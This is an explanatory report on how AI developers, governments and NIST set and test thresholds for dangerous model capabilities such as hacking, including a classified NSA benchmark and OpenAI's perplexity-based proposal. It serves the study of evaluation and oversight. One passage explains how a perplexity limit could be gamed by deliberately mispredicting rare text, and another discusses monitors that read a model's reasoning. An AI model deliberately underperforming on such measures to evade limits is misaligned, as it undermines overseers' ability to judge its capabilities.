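In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers compare their risk estimates with risk thresholds when deciding whether to deploy a model. Schuett, Williams and colleagues told the institute that the estimates were too unreliable to determine that decision. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several.

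According to their comments, most developers already worked in roughly this way. A developer described the threats, then used uplift studies and risk thresholds to define levels of ability. It could deploy a model that had reached a level of concern only if adequate safeguards were in place.

Birch could work backward from its limit of ten deaths. With one attempt a year and 3,200 deaths per successful attack, the model could add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success. With ten attempts and 100,000 deaths, it could add only 0.001 points. At the low end of both ranges, Birch could accept any increase at all, so the uncertainty is as large as before. Ruling out an increase of even 0.3 points would take tens of thousands of participants, so Birch would probably choose a threshold it could afford to measure.

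The main advantage of GovAI's approach is that Birch has to argue about attackers and death tolls before it has a finished model to sell. An outsider can also check whether the model crossed the threshold, even if nobody can prove that the threshold is set correctly.

There is still a good case for risk thresholds. Under a capability threshold, someone still has to estimate risk to decide whether the safeguards are "adequate". A capability threshold can also treat releases with different risks the same way. Releasing a model's weights is probably more dangerous than offering the same model through a monitored service, even though the test results may be identical. With a risk threshold, the public can also see how much harm the developer considers acceptable, and can dispute it without understanding the tests.

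The GovAI researchers accepted part of this and recommended using both kinds of threshold. They also admitted there were no best practices for setting either. Developers could borrow limits from other industries, weigh harms against benefits, survey the public or look at the risks people already accept. These methods could easily lead to different limits.

They proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. An early safety case for AI might argue only that a model stays below the developer's capability thresholds. A fuller one would explain why those thresholds keep the risk acceptable, so an assessor could challenge Birch's figure of one attempt a year.

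### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Developers have written most of the thresholds now in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would explain when a risk became intolerable and what they would do about it.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws. It is "Critical" if it can, without human help, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

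These definitions describe the feared ability much more closely than a score on Alder's exam, but they leave much room for interpretation. Birch's model took over three of five practice networks. Whether that makes it High depends on whether the networks were "reasonably" well defended, and OpenAI's definition specifies neither a success rate nor a standard network.

As a precaution, OpenAI first treated a model as High level for hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It formally put Astra at that level on September 1 and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

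Treating a level as reached when a developer cannot rule it out reverses the burden of proof. For example, a company might define a dangerous model as one that succeeds in at least 20 percent of attempts on a well-defended network. If the company tests the model ten times and waits for proof that it is dangerous, the model needs five successes before the whole 95 percent Wilson interval is above 20 percent. Under the cautious rule, even ten failures in ten attempts are not enough to clear the model, because the interval extends to 28 percent. Clearing it would take 16 failures in a row.

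The cautious rule also encourages testing, because a company that tests too little has to add safeguards. However, neither of OpenAI's levels comes with a number like 20 percent, and "cannot rule out" does not specify how much doubt is enough. Two teams could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the doubt was reasonable.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much can depend on such a judgment. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but to check the second, an outsider would need to know the test results and how much help with a novel weapon Anthropic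 would consider significant.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union have turned parts of this practice into legal expectations, but neither has specified what level of ability is too dangerous.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess them. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its severity, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold also needs a probability, but the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

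SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework. NIST's guidance is an obvious candidate, so although it is voluntary, it could affect what companies write in their compulsory frameworks. But NIST has not published a threshold for dangerous abilities, so for now a developer can take only methods from it.

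The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail about the form of a threshold. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. It also has to justify its choices and leave a margin of safety.

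Requiring a company to define a tier its model has not reached is sensible because the company must describe a more dangerous model before building one. The company still chooses the level of each tier. Under the AI Act, European standards are meant to eventually replace the code, so a NIST threshold would have no automatic legal force in the EU.

### The classified threshold

The US government has set up a separate process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine when an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model".

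They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

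NIST has a small role. Tom's Hardware lists it among the agencies that build the benchmark, but under the order, the responsible agencies only consult NIST's director. The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

A White House official said in early August that the framework had met its deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that it was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with foreign governments, which could affect joint testing with bodies such as UK AISI.

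### One body to set and apply the standard

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) mainly criticizes the NSA's dual role. Under its reading of the order, the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold or to the designation of a particular model. Either way, nobody outside the process can catch a mistake in the benchmark or notice if the government treats two similar models differently.

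The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. It suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, among others. These centers already have secure facilities and specialists, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

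This would be a real but incomplete improvement. The centers would be independent of AI companies but would get most of their income from the government, and some already work closely with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking. They would be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark, but less so to object if officials applied the threshold more strictly to a company they disliked.

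Critics think two cases already bear out that concern. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two cases made the program voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal advocacy group, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from different political premises.

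The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a licensing requirement, and the export controls came under a separate power. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The timing is more troubling for measurement, because the government restricted all these models before it had finished the framework. Companies therefore could not have known in advance what result would lead to a restriction.

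### The case for secrecy

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions.

Hickok objects to how much else is secret. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Developers who lack security clearance may not learn how their own model scored. Nobody outside could tell whether the government was applying its threshold consistently.

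De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government has published the limits that trigger those controls, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can look up the limit to see whether it needs permission. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or ability and backed by secret tests.

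The comparison works better for computing power than for ability. Anyone who makes an encryption product knows the length of its key. A developer can find out whether its model is good at hacking only by testing it, and a public limit of, say, 40 percent on a secret benchmark would not help it. The government could instead publish a description of the ability that concerns it, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, and some harmless example tasks. Developers could then build their own similar tests. They would sometimes misjudge borderline models, but they would know much better what the government was looking for.

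### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Companies could also agree on thresholds among themselves. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a document it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, so lower values are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts as well, on average, as one that has narrowed each choice to two equally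 likely options.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the log-perplexities that Pachocki published, which OpenAI measured on its internal computer code. The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
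|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single, continuous number that developers already track. It also accounts for improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power misses. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model's perplexity stays the same while the number of operations used to train it falls.

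Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, so nobody could have predicted from a value of 0.76 that a model could solve open problems or break into networks. A model can also become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without any change in its perplexity. A related problem is that the harness can greatly change the same model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

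Comparisons between companies are also difficult because developers use different test documents and split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 80. If one model splits the document into 100 pieces and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.64. Developers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also need a common set of documents that none of them had used in training. OpenAI's internal code would be an awkward choice because its competitors cannot see it.

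A limit on perplexity would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one piece of text in every thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1. A model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.86 without losing any ability that mattered. Inspectors would catch such a crude trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

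Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though they think other ways of slowing development would be better. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it uses a concrete number. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also calls it a good candidate for one of several measures.

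OpenAI did not propose a value for the first threshold, but it said the criteria for passing it should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example was finding a successor to the current method, in which monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. So a developer would need one measurement to tell whether it had reached the threshold and another to tell whether it could continue, and there is no agreed test yet for the second.

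OpenAI has a commercial interest in a shared rule. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost, and a common threshold would place a similar burden on its rivals. The proposal could still be worthwhile, since companies are more likely to be cautious if their competitors have to be. But The Vanguard USA found no sign in Pachocki's essay or in press coverage that another developer had agreed to it.

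### Whether NIST should set the thresholds

The GovAI researchers told the U.S. AI Safety Institute that they expected NIST to be the executive branch institution best placed to define which models its guidance covers. NIST has the technical staff, publishes drafts and takes comments from outsiders. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but it has published nothing that a developer could use to predict a decision.

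A public threshold would also give auditors a standard to check companies against. The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their deadline for setting minimum standards for their internal controls is January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are finished.

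However, measurement cannot settle how many expected deaths are acceptable. NIST has no special authority to decide this and, as a non-regulatory agency, could not enforce its decision. If it set an official limit, companies might stop looking for problems once a model was under it, and a limit chosen for the models of 2026 could be badly out of date a year later. The administration also paused CAISI's reports in June, and an agency that can be told not to publish its results could also be told to change a limit.

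NIST could avoid most of these problems by defining levels of capability without deciding which are acceptable. It maintains the country's standards for weight but does not decide how heavy a truck may be on a particular bridge. For hacking, it could describe a series of levels, from finding known flaws in small programs to taking over a defended network without help. Each level would need a type of test, a minimum elicitation effort, a success rate and a rule for uncertain results. Developers would then report the level their model had reached, or the level they could not rule out, and the safeguards they applied at that level.

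Congress or a regulator could later make one of those levels a legal limit. Until then, developers could still choose their own risk tolerance, but they would have to state it in terms that others could compare. Alder could no longer satisfy the guidance with an exam score of 58 percent. It would have to test its model on networks, as Birch did, or report that it had not ruled out the higher level.

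## Writing a common standard for testing

Even if every developer reported its models' hacking ability on the same set of levels, outsiders could compare the reports only if the companies tested in similar ways. Other industries usually handle this with technical standards. A technical standard is a document of common rules or requirements that a recognized body has approved by consensus. In the United States, private organizations write most technical standards, and their members agree on the text. NIST's guidance is different because NIST alone decides the final wording after reading the comments.

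### How a NIST draft becomes a standard

NIST began its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025 in response to requests for AI standards that could be written quickly and would draw on many kinds of experts who rarely help write standards. These aims conflict because a larger group usually takes longer to agree, so NIST does much of the consultation before the formal process begins. It publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. It then gives the result, called a zero draft, to a standards body as a proposal.

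The draft on testing would go through INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector. INCITS/AI represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee run jointly by two international standards organizations, ISO and the IEC. INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. SC 42's members would then negotiate the wording, and could remove NIST's requirements or add stricter ones. NIST expects to have no more influence over the wording than an ordinary contributor.

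At the launch, the topic was "Methods and metrics" for TEVV, according to *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States. By July 2025 NIST was planning a general framework instead, and NIST now says on its project page that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". According to NIST, it adjusted its topics to minimize overlap with existing standards projects. The original topic was closer to the concrete metrics that the Federation of American Scientists had found missing from NIST's guidance in 2023.

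### The July 2025 outline

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) is a 17-page outline with five clauses and two appendices. It leaves out methods partly because they are changing too fast to standardize. Most of its substance is in the clauses on concepts and on what an organization needs to have in place.

NIST uses TEVV as a single term in the AI RMF. In the outline, it separates the four parts:

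- **Evaluation** is the broadest term. It means determining whether, or how far, something meets defined criteria, using a documented method. The result can be a number or a description.
- **Verification** is an evaluation of whether a product meets its specification.
- **Validation** is an evaluation of whether a product meets the requirements of a particular use.
- **Testing** is one method of evaluation. It measures a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

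These definitions clarify part of the difficulty with frontier models. Validating a system requires knowing its use, its setting and the needs of the organization that will use it. The developer of a general-purpose model can test it and verify it against a specification, but can validate it only for the uses the developer knows about. A hospital that builds a tool on the model can validate the tool, although it knows much less than the developer about how the model works.

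The definition of testing is close to the strict sense of operationalizing guidance, because two competent teams should be able to repeat the procedure. In the hypothetical case, Alder's exam would easily count as a test. Birch's penetration testers improvised for two weeks, so their work would be an evaluation but probably not a test, unless they wrote down a procedure that others could follow. Alder's result would get the stricter label even though it was less informative about attacks on networks.

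Under the outline's fifth clause, an organization first sets objectives with input from interested parties, then turns them into requirements, and then chooses evaluation activities that can show whether it has met those requirements. Budget, skills, time and technical limits restrict all three steps. NIST gives the example of an organization that wants to evaluate a system's security but looks only at the model. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they would not describe the security of the whole system.

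Alder made a similar mistake. A suitable requirement might have been that its model, when given standard attack software, fails to take over any of ten practice networks. If Alder had written that down first, it would probably have noticed that an exam was the wrong method.

NIST accepts that organizations cannot turn every aim into a test. Organizations can sometimes evaluate a broad concept directly, for example by asking users whether they are satisfied instead of breaking satisfaction into metrics. The results are likely to be less precise and less reliable, however. NIST also expects that some heavily debated aims, including some ethical ones, may never be possible to evaluate fully.

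The proposed documentation rules are the most useful part for an outsider. Evaluators would report what they could and could not measure, how accurate, generalizable and uncertain the results are, and why they made their choices. They would also explain how changes over time or in the system's surroundings might affect the results. The statement of uncertainty would be a real addition to the Measure subcategories.

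### No full draft yet

NIST accepted comments on the outline until September 12, 2025, and planned to write the full text next. It does not seem to have published that text by December 2026. The project page, last updated on July 30, 2026, lists only the outline. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, says in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST was still turning the outlines and comments into concrete text.

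So there is no later version to compare with the outline, and NIST still has the project. INCITS/AI has no finished proposal to consider, and any proposal would go to INCITS/AI before SC 42.

The project's other topic, documentation, is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposed what developers should publish about their models and datasets. It was the first document released under the project, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until September 16 and said the next revision might be the last. The project was meant to speed up standards, but this first draft took 16 months from the project's start, and the testing draft has already taken longer. The formal negotiations have not begun for either.

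NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which appeared on August 7, is easy to confuse with the missing draft but is a separate document. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. The organization tests a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data about the concepts it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". The method covers many kinds of AI, including agents, and could help a company that does not know where to start. But two companies with different objectives would build different assessments, so their results would not normally be comparable.

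### What an assessor could check

Like the AI RMF, the outline leaves the main decisions to the developer, who chooses the objective, the requirement and the method. But the outline would also require the developer to explain in writing how these connect, and an assessor could look for gaps in that reasoning.

| What the developer records | What an assessor could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
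| An objective | Whether the developer set it before testing and consulted the right people | Whether another developer would choose the same objective |
| A requirement | Whether it follows from the objective and is measurable | Whether the pass mark is strict enough |
| A method and the reasons for it | Whether the method can show that the model meets the requirement | Whether a different method would give a different answer |
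| Limits and uncertainty | Whether the conclusions go beyond the results | Whether the testers put enough effort into elicitation |

Measure 1.1 did not require Alder to justify its exam. Under a standard that followed the outline, an assessor could cite a missing or weak explanation as a fault. AISI's guidance asked for a similar analysis, but it is still a draft and covers only misuse. A standard from ISO and the IEC would apply to every kind of AI, and customers could refer to it in contracts.

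The standard's effect will depend largely on whether its final text uses "shall" or "should". In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and an assessor can certify that a company has met a standard only if the standard contains requirements. The outline describes most of its fifth clause as "guidance". If SC 42 keeps that approach, a developer could leave out the explanation without violating a requirement.

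Even a standard full of requirements would not make results comparable. Suppose Alder drops its exam and, like Birch, tests its model on practice networks. The two companies have identical models, objectives and networks. Alder gives its model a small computing budget and one attempt at each network, and the model succeeds 15 percent of the time. Birch allows a larger budget, which raises the chance of success to 30 percent per attempt. It also allows five attempts at each network and counts the network as taken if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, Birch's result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

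Both companies could justify their methods and document them perfectly. A reader could convert Birch's 83 percent to 30 percent per attempt using only the counting rule. But someone would have to run the test again to find out what Alder's model would have done with Birch's budget.

Developers' results are comparable only if they use the same tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule. NIST promises "common data, metrics, and scoring" in its AI Technology Evaluation program, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST can offer this because it runs the tests itself, but none of them covers severe misuse yet.

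The outline therefore leaves the same gap as the AI RMF, but makes it easier to see. NIST envisions the standard working alongside more specific ISO and IEC standards on AI testing. SC 42 could later adopt one for hacking tests, perhaps using the benchmarking practices in AI 800-2. A developer could then use the general standard to decide whether that test suited its objective. Without the specific standards, the general one would mainly help developers better explain their results, which still could not be compared.

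### The case for a separate appendix on frontier models

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) thought the outline paid too little attention to what makes advanced general-purpose models hard to evaluate. Test requirements are fairly easy to write for software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which abilities to test for.

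The forum asked NIST for an appendix with separate guidance on these models. It pointed to practices from its own technical reports, including three kinds of capability assessment:

- relative capability assessments, which compare a model with others;
- bottleneck assessments, which examine the steps that limit an attacker;
- threat simulations, which imitate a harmful use more fully.

The forum also wanted guidance on third-party assessment, in which outsiders might confirm a developer's internal tests, apply their own methods, or add expertise and staff that the developer lacks. For biological risks, it asked for consultation with people such as virologists who have advanced degrees and laboratory experience. It wanted the standard to explain how to measure marginal risk and how testing a model differs from testing a finished system with safeguards.

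Much of this overlaps with AISI's unfinished guidance on misuse, which also covers bottlenecks, marginal risk and outside experts. An appendix could be another way to get those ideas into a final document. It would also solve a problem NIST had in writing one AI RMF for very different organizations, since a frontier developer could follow the appendix and a retailer could ignore it.

The forum has an interest in the outcome because it is an industry-supported nonprofit whose reports reflect a consensus among its member firms. If NIST relied mainly on those reports, the companies would help write the rules for judging their own tests and would probably favor practices they already follow. Those practices may still be good, because developers have done more of these assessments than almost anyone else. But NIST would need to check them against the experience of outside testers, especially on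 how independent an assessor should be.

The appendix would also not make different developers' results comparable unless it went further than the forum asked, because two developers could both carry out a threat simulation but use different networks, tools and budgets.

Before it finishes the draft, NIST should also settle a question raised at the forum, whether the standard will cover evaluations done for certification. The outline mentions both certification and model improvement as purposes but doesn't make clear whether the standard will cover certification. A developer may evaluate a model to improve it, while a certifier evaluates it to decide whether it conforms to a standard. The methods overlap, but a developer can change a test halfway through if it learns something useful, which a certifier generally cannot do.

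### Kinds of evaluation that TEVV might miss

Hugging Face, whose platform hosts more than 2 million public AI models, welcomed NIST's decision not to prescribe methods but argued that TEVV is only one of several approaches to evaluation. Others include benchmarking, safety tests under hostile conditions, studies of a system's real-world effects, and exploratory work that looks for unexpected behavior.

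This is partly a disagreement about words, because NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to cover most of that list. The exception is exploratory work, because NIST defines evaluation as a comparison with criteria, and a tester looking for an unknown ability has no criterion for it yet. This omission is important for frontier models because developers discover many abilities only after training. NIST could fix it by letting exploration come before the objectives, so that a surprising result leads to a new objective and then to a proper test.

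Hugging Face also wanted the standard to cover validity in more detail. It suggested, for example, checking whether a model still scores well when testers reorder the answers to a multiple-choice question or turn it into a fill-in-the-blank question. A large drop in score would suggest that the model had memorized the format. Hugging Face also asked for accepted thresholds for reliability, such as how often two graders should agree. An assessor could check results against such a threshold, but meeting it would not show that the graders were measuring the right thing.

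On contamination, Hugging Face cited findings that models could retrieve about 3 percent of benchmark questions from public sources, and that performance fell by 15 percent without this leakage. The second figure presumably applies only to the leaked questions, because getting them all wrong would lower the total score by only about 3 points. If scores on those questions fell by 15 points, the total would fall by about half a point. That drop is small for an average benchmark but could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

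Some of the company's requests would benefit its own business. It asked NIST to build on model cards, a widely used format for describing models, and to try out parts of the framework on platforms such as its own. A trial is still a good idea whoever hosts it, because NIST could find out before the formal negotiations whether different teams interpret the same clause the same way.

### What business groups wanted from flexibility

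The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which lobbies for American business, praised voluntary standards because they leave room for rapid technological change. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, liked NIST's choice of an overarching framework over "prescriptive TEVV methods". Both groups' members would have to carry out whatever the standard required, so they have a clear interest in keeping it flexible.

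But both groups also asked for more detail. They wanted adversarial evaluation, such as red-teaming, moved from the methods appendix into the main text. They asked for coverage of AI agents, monitoring after release and a common scale for rating the severity of problems. TechNet suggested adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate software flaws.

All eight of the Chamber's recommendations also appear in TechNet's letter, often in similar terms. The shared recommendations may reflect one industry position more than two separate judgments, so NIST should be careful about counting them twice.

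TechNet made the request most relevant to comparability, proposing a library of mathematically defined metrics for different risks so that customers could compare models and vendors. Companies would choose metrics from the library according to their circumstances and risk tolerance. Two developers that chose the same metric would calculate it in the same way, which would be an improvement on the AI RMF. But developers could still choose different metrics, or apply the same one to tasks of very different difficulty.

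The request conflicts with flexibility less than it may seem, because TechNet's members both develop and use AI. Sellers of AI models benefit from freedom to choose their tests, but buyers are better off if every seller has used the same one.

### Finding out whether a standard works

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether AI standards achieve their aims. Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST. NIST published it, but it does not necessarily represent the agency's views. Lane presents the approach as a starting point for discussion, and nobody has yet applied it to a standard.

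The approach begins with a theory of change, an account of how an action is supposed to lead to a result. For a testing standard, it might look like this:

1. **Inputs:** experts' time, research and comments.
2. **Activities:** drafting and negotiation in the standards body.
3. **Outputs:** a published standard.
4. **Outcomes:** developers adopt the standard, and assessors begin to check against it.
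5. **Goals:** developers measure their systems in comparable ways, and people have good reason to trust the results.

Lane treats adoption as the main outcome, because a standard that nobody uses cannot have much effect. Evaluators could measure adoption through downloads, citations and surveys, or by comparing companies' published reports with what the standard recommends. Comparing reports is the best of these methods for frontier models, because an employee can download a standard without the company changing its tests.

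Evaluators also need to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Developers' methods may improve anyway, and the companies that adopt a standard first may already be the most careful. Evaluators can address both problems by comparing the change among adopters with the change among similar companies that did not adopt the standard.

Suppose that two independent teams test the same model for the same risk. Before the standard, their results differ by an average of 20 points at companies that later adopt it and 24 points at companies that don't. A year later, the gaps are 12 and 18 points. The gap has shrunk by 8 points among adopters and 6 points among the others, so the standard's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

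The method is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are so few of them. If they all adopted the standard, there would be no comparison group, and if all but one did, any difference in outcomes could be due to something else about that developer. Lane acknowledges that some evaluations may be impossible because there are too few cases. Waiting for long-term results is also a problem. She notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and a testing standard for AI could be obsolete much sooner.

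Because there are too few developers to study, evaluators could study testing teams instead. They could recruit 30 teams to test the same model for the same feared misuse, and randomly assign ten to use the new standard, ten to use AI 800-2 and ten to use only the AI RMF. If the new standard made results more comparable, results should vary less among the teams using it than within either of the other groups. An independent group could also check whether the teams' reports were complete enough for someone else to repeat the work.

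Under the July 2025 outline, the teams using the new standard would probably write the best explanations of what they did. There is much less reason to expect their scores to agree, because each team would still choose its own tasks, budget and scoring rule. The scores might also agree for the wrong reason if all ten teams chose the same convenient exam, so the evaluators would also have to check whether the tests measured the feared misuse.

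Lane recommends designing an evaluation and collecting the first data before a standard takes effect. In one passage she goes too far, claiming that standards written with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test. But her advice on timing is easy to follow here because NIST has not published the full draft and could still measure how much testing teams disagree without it.
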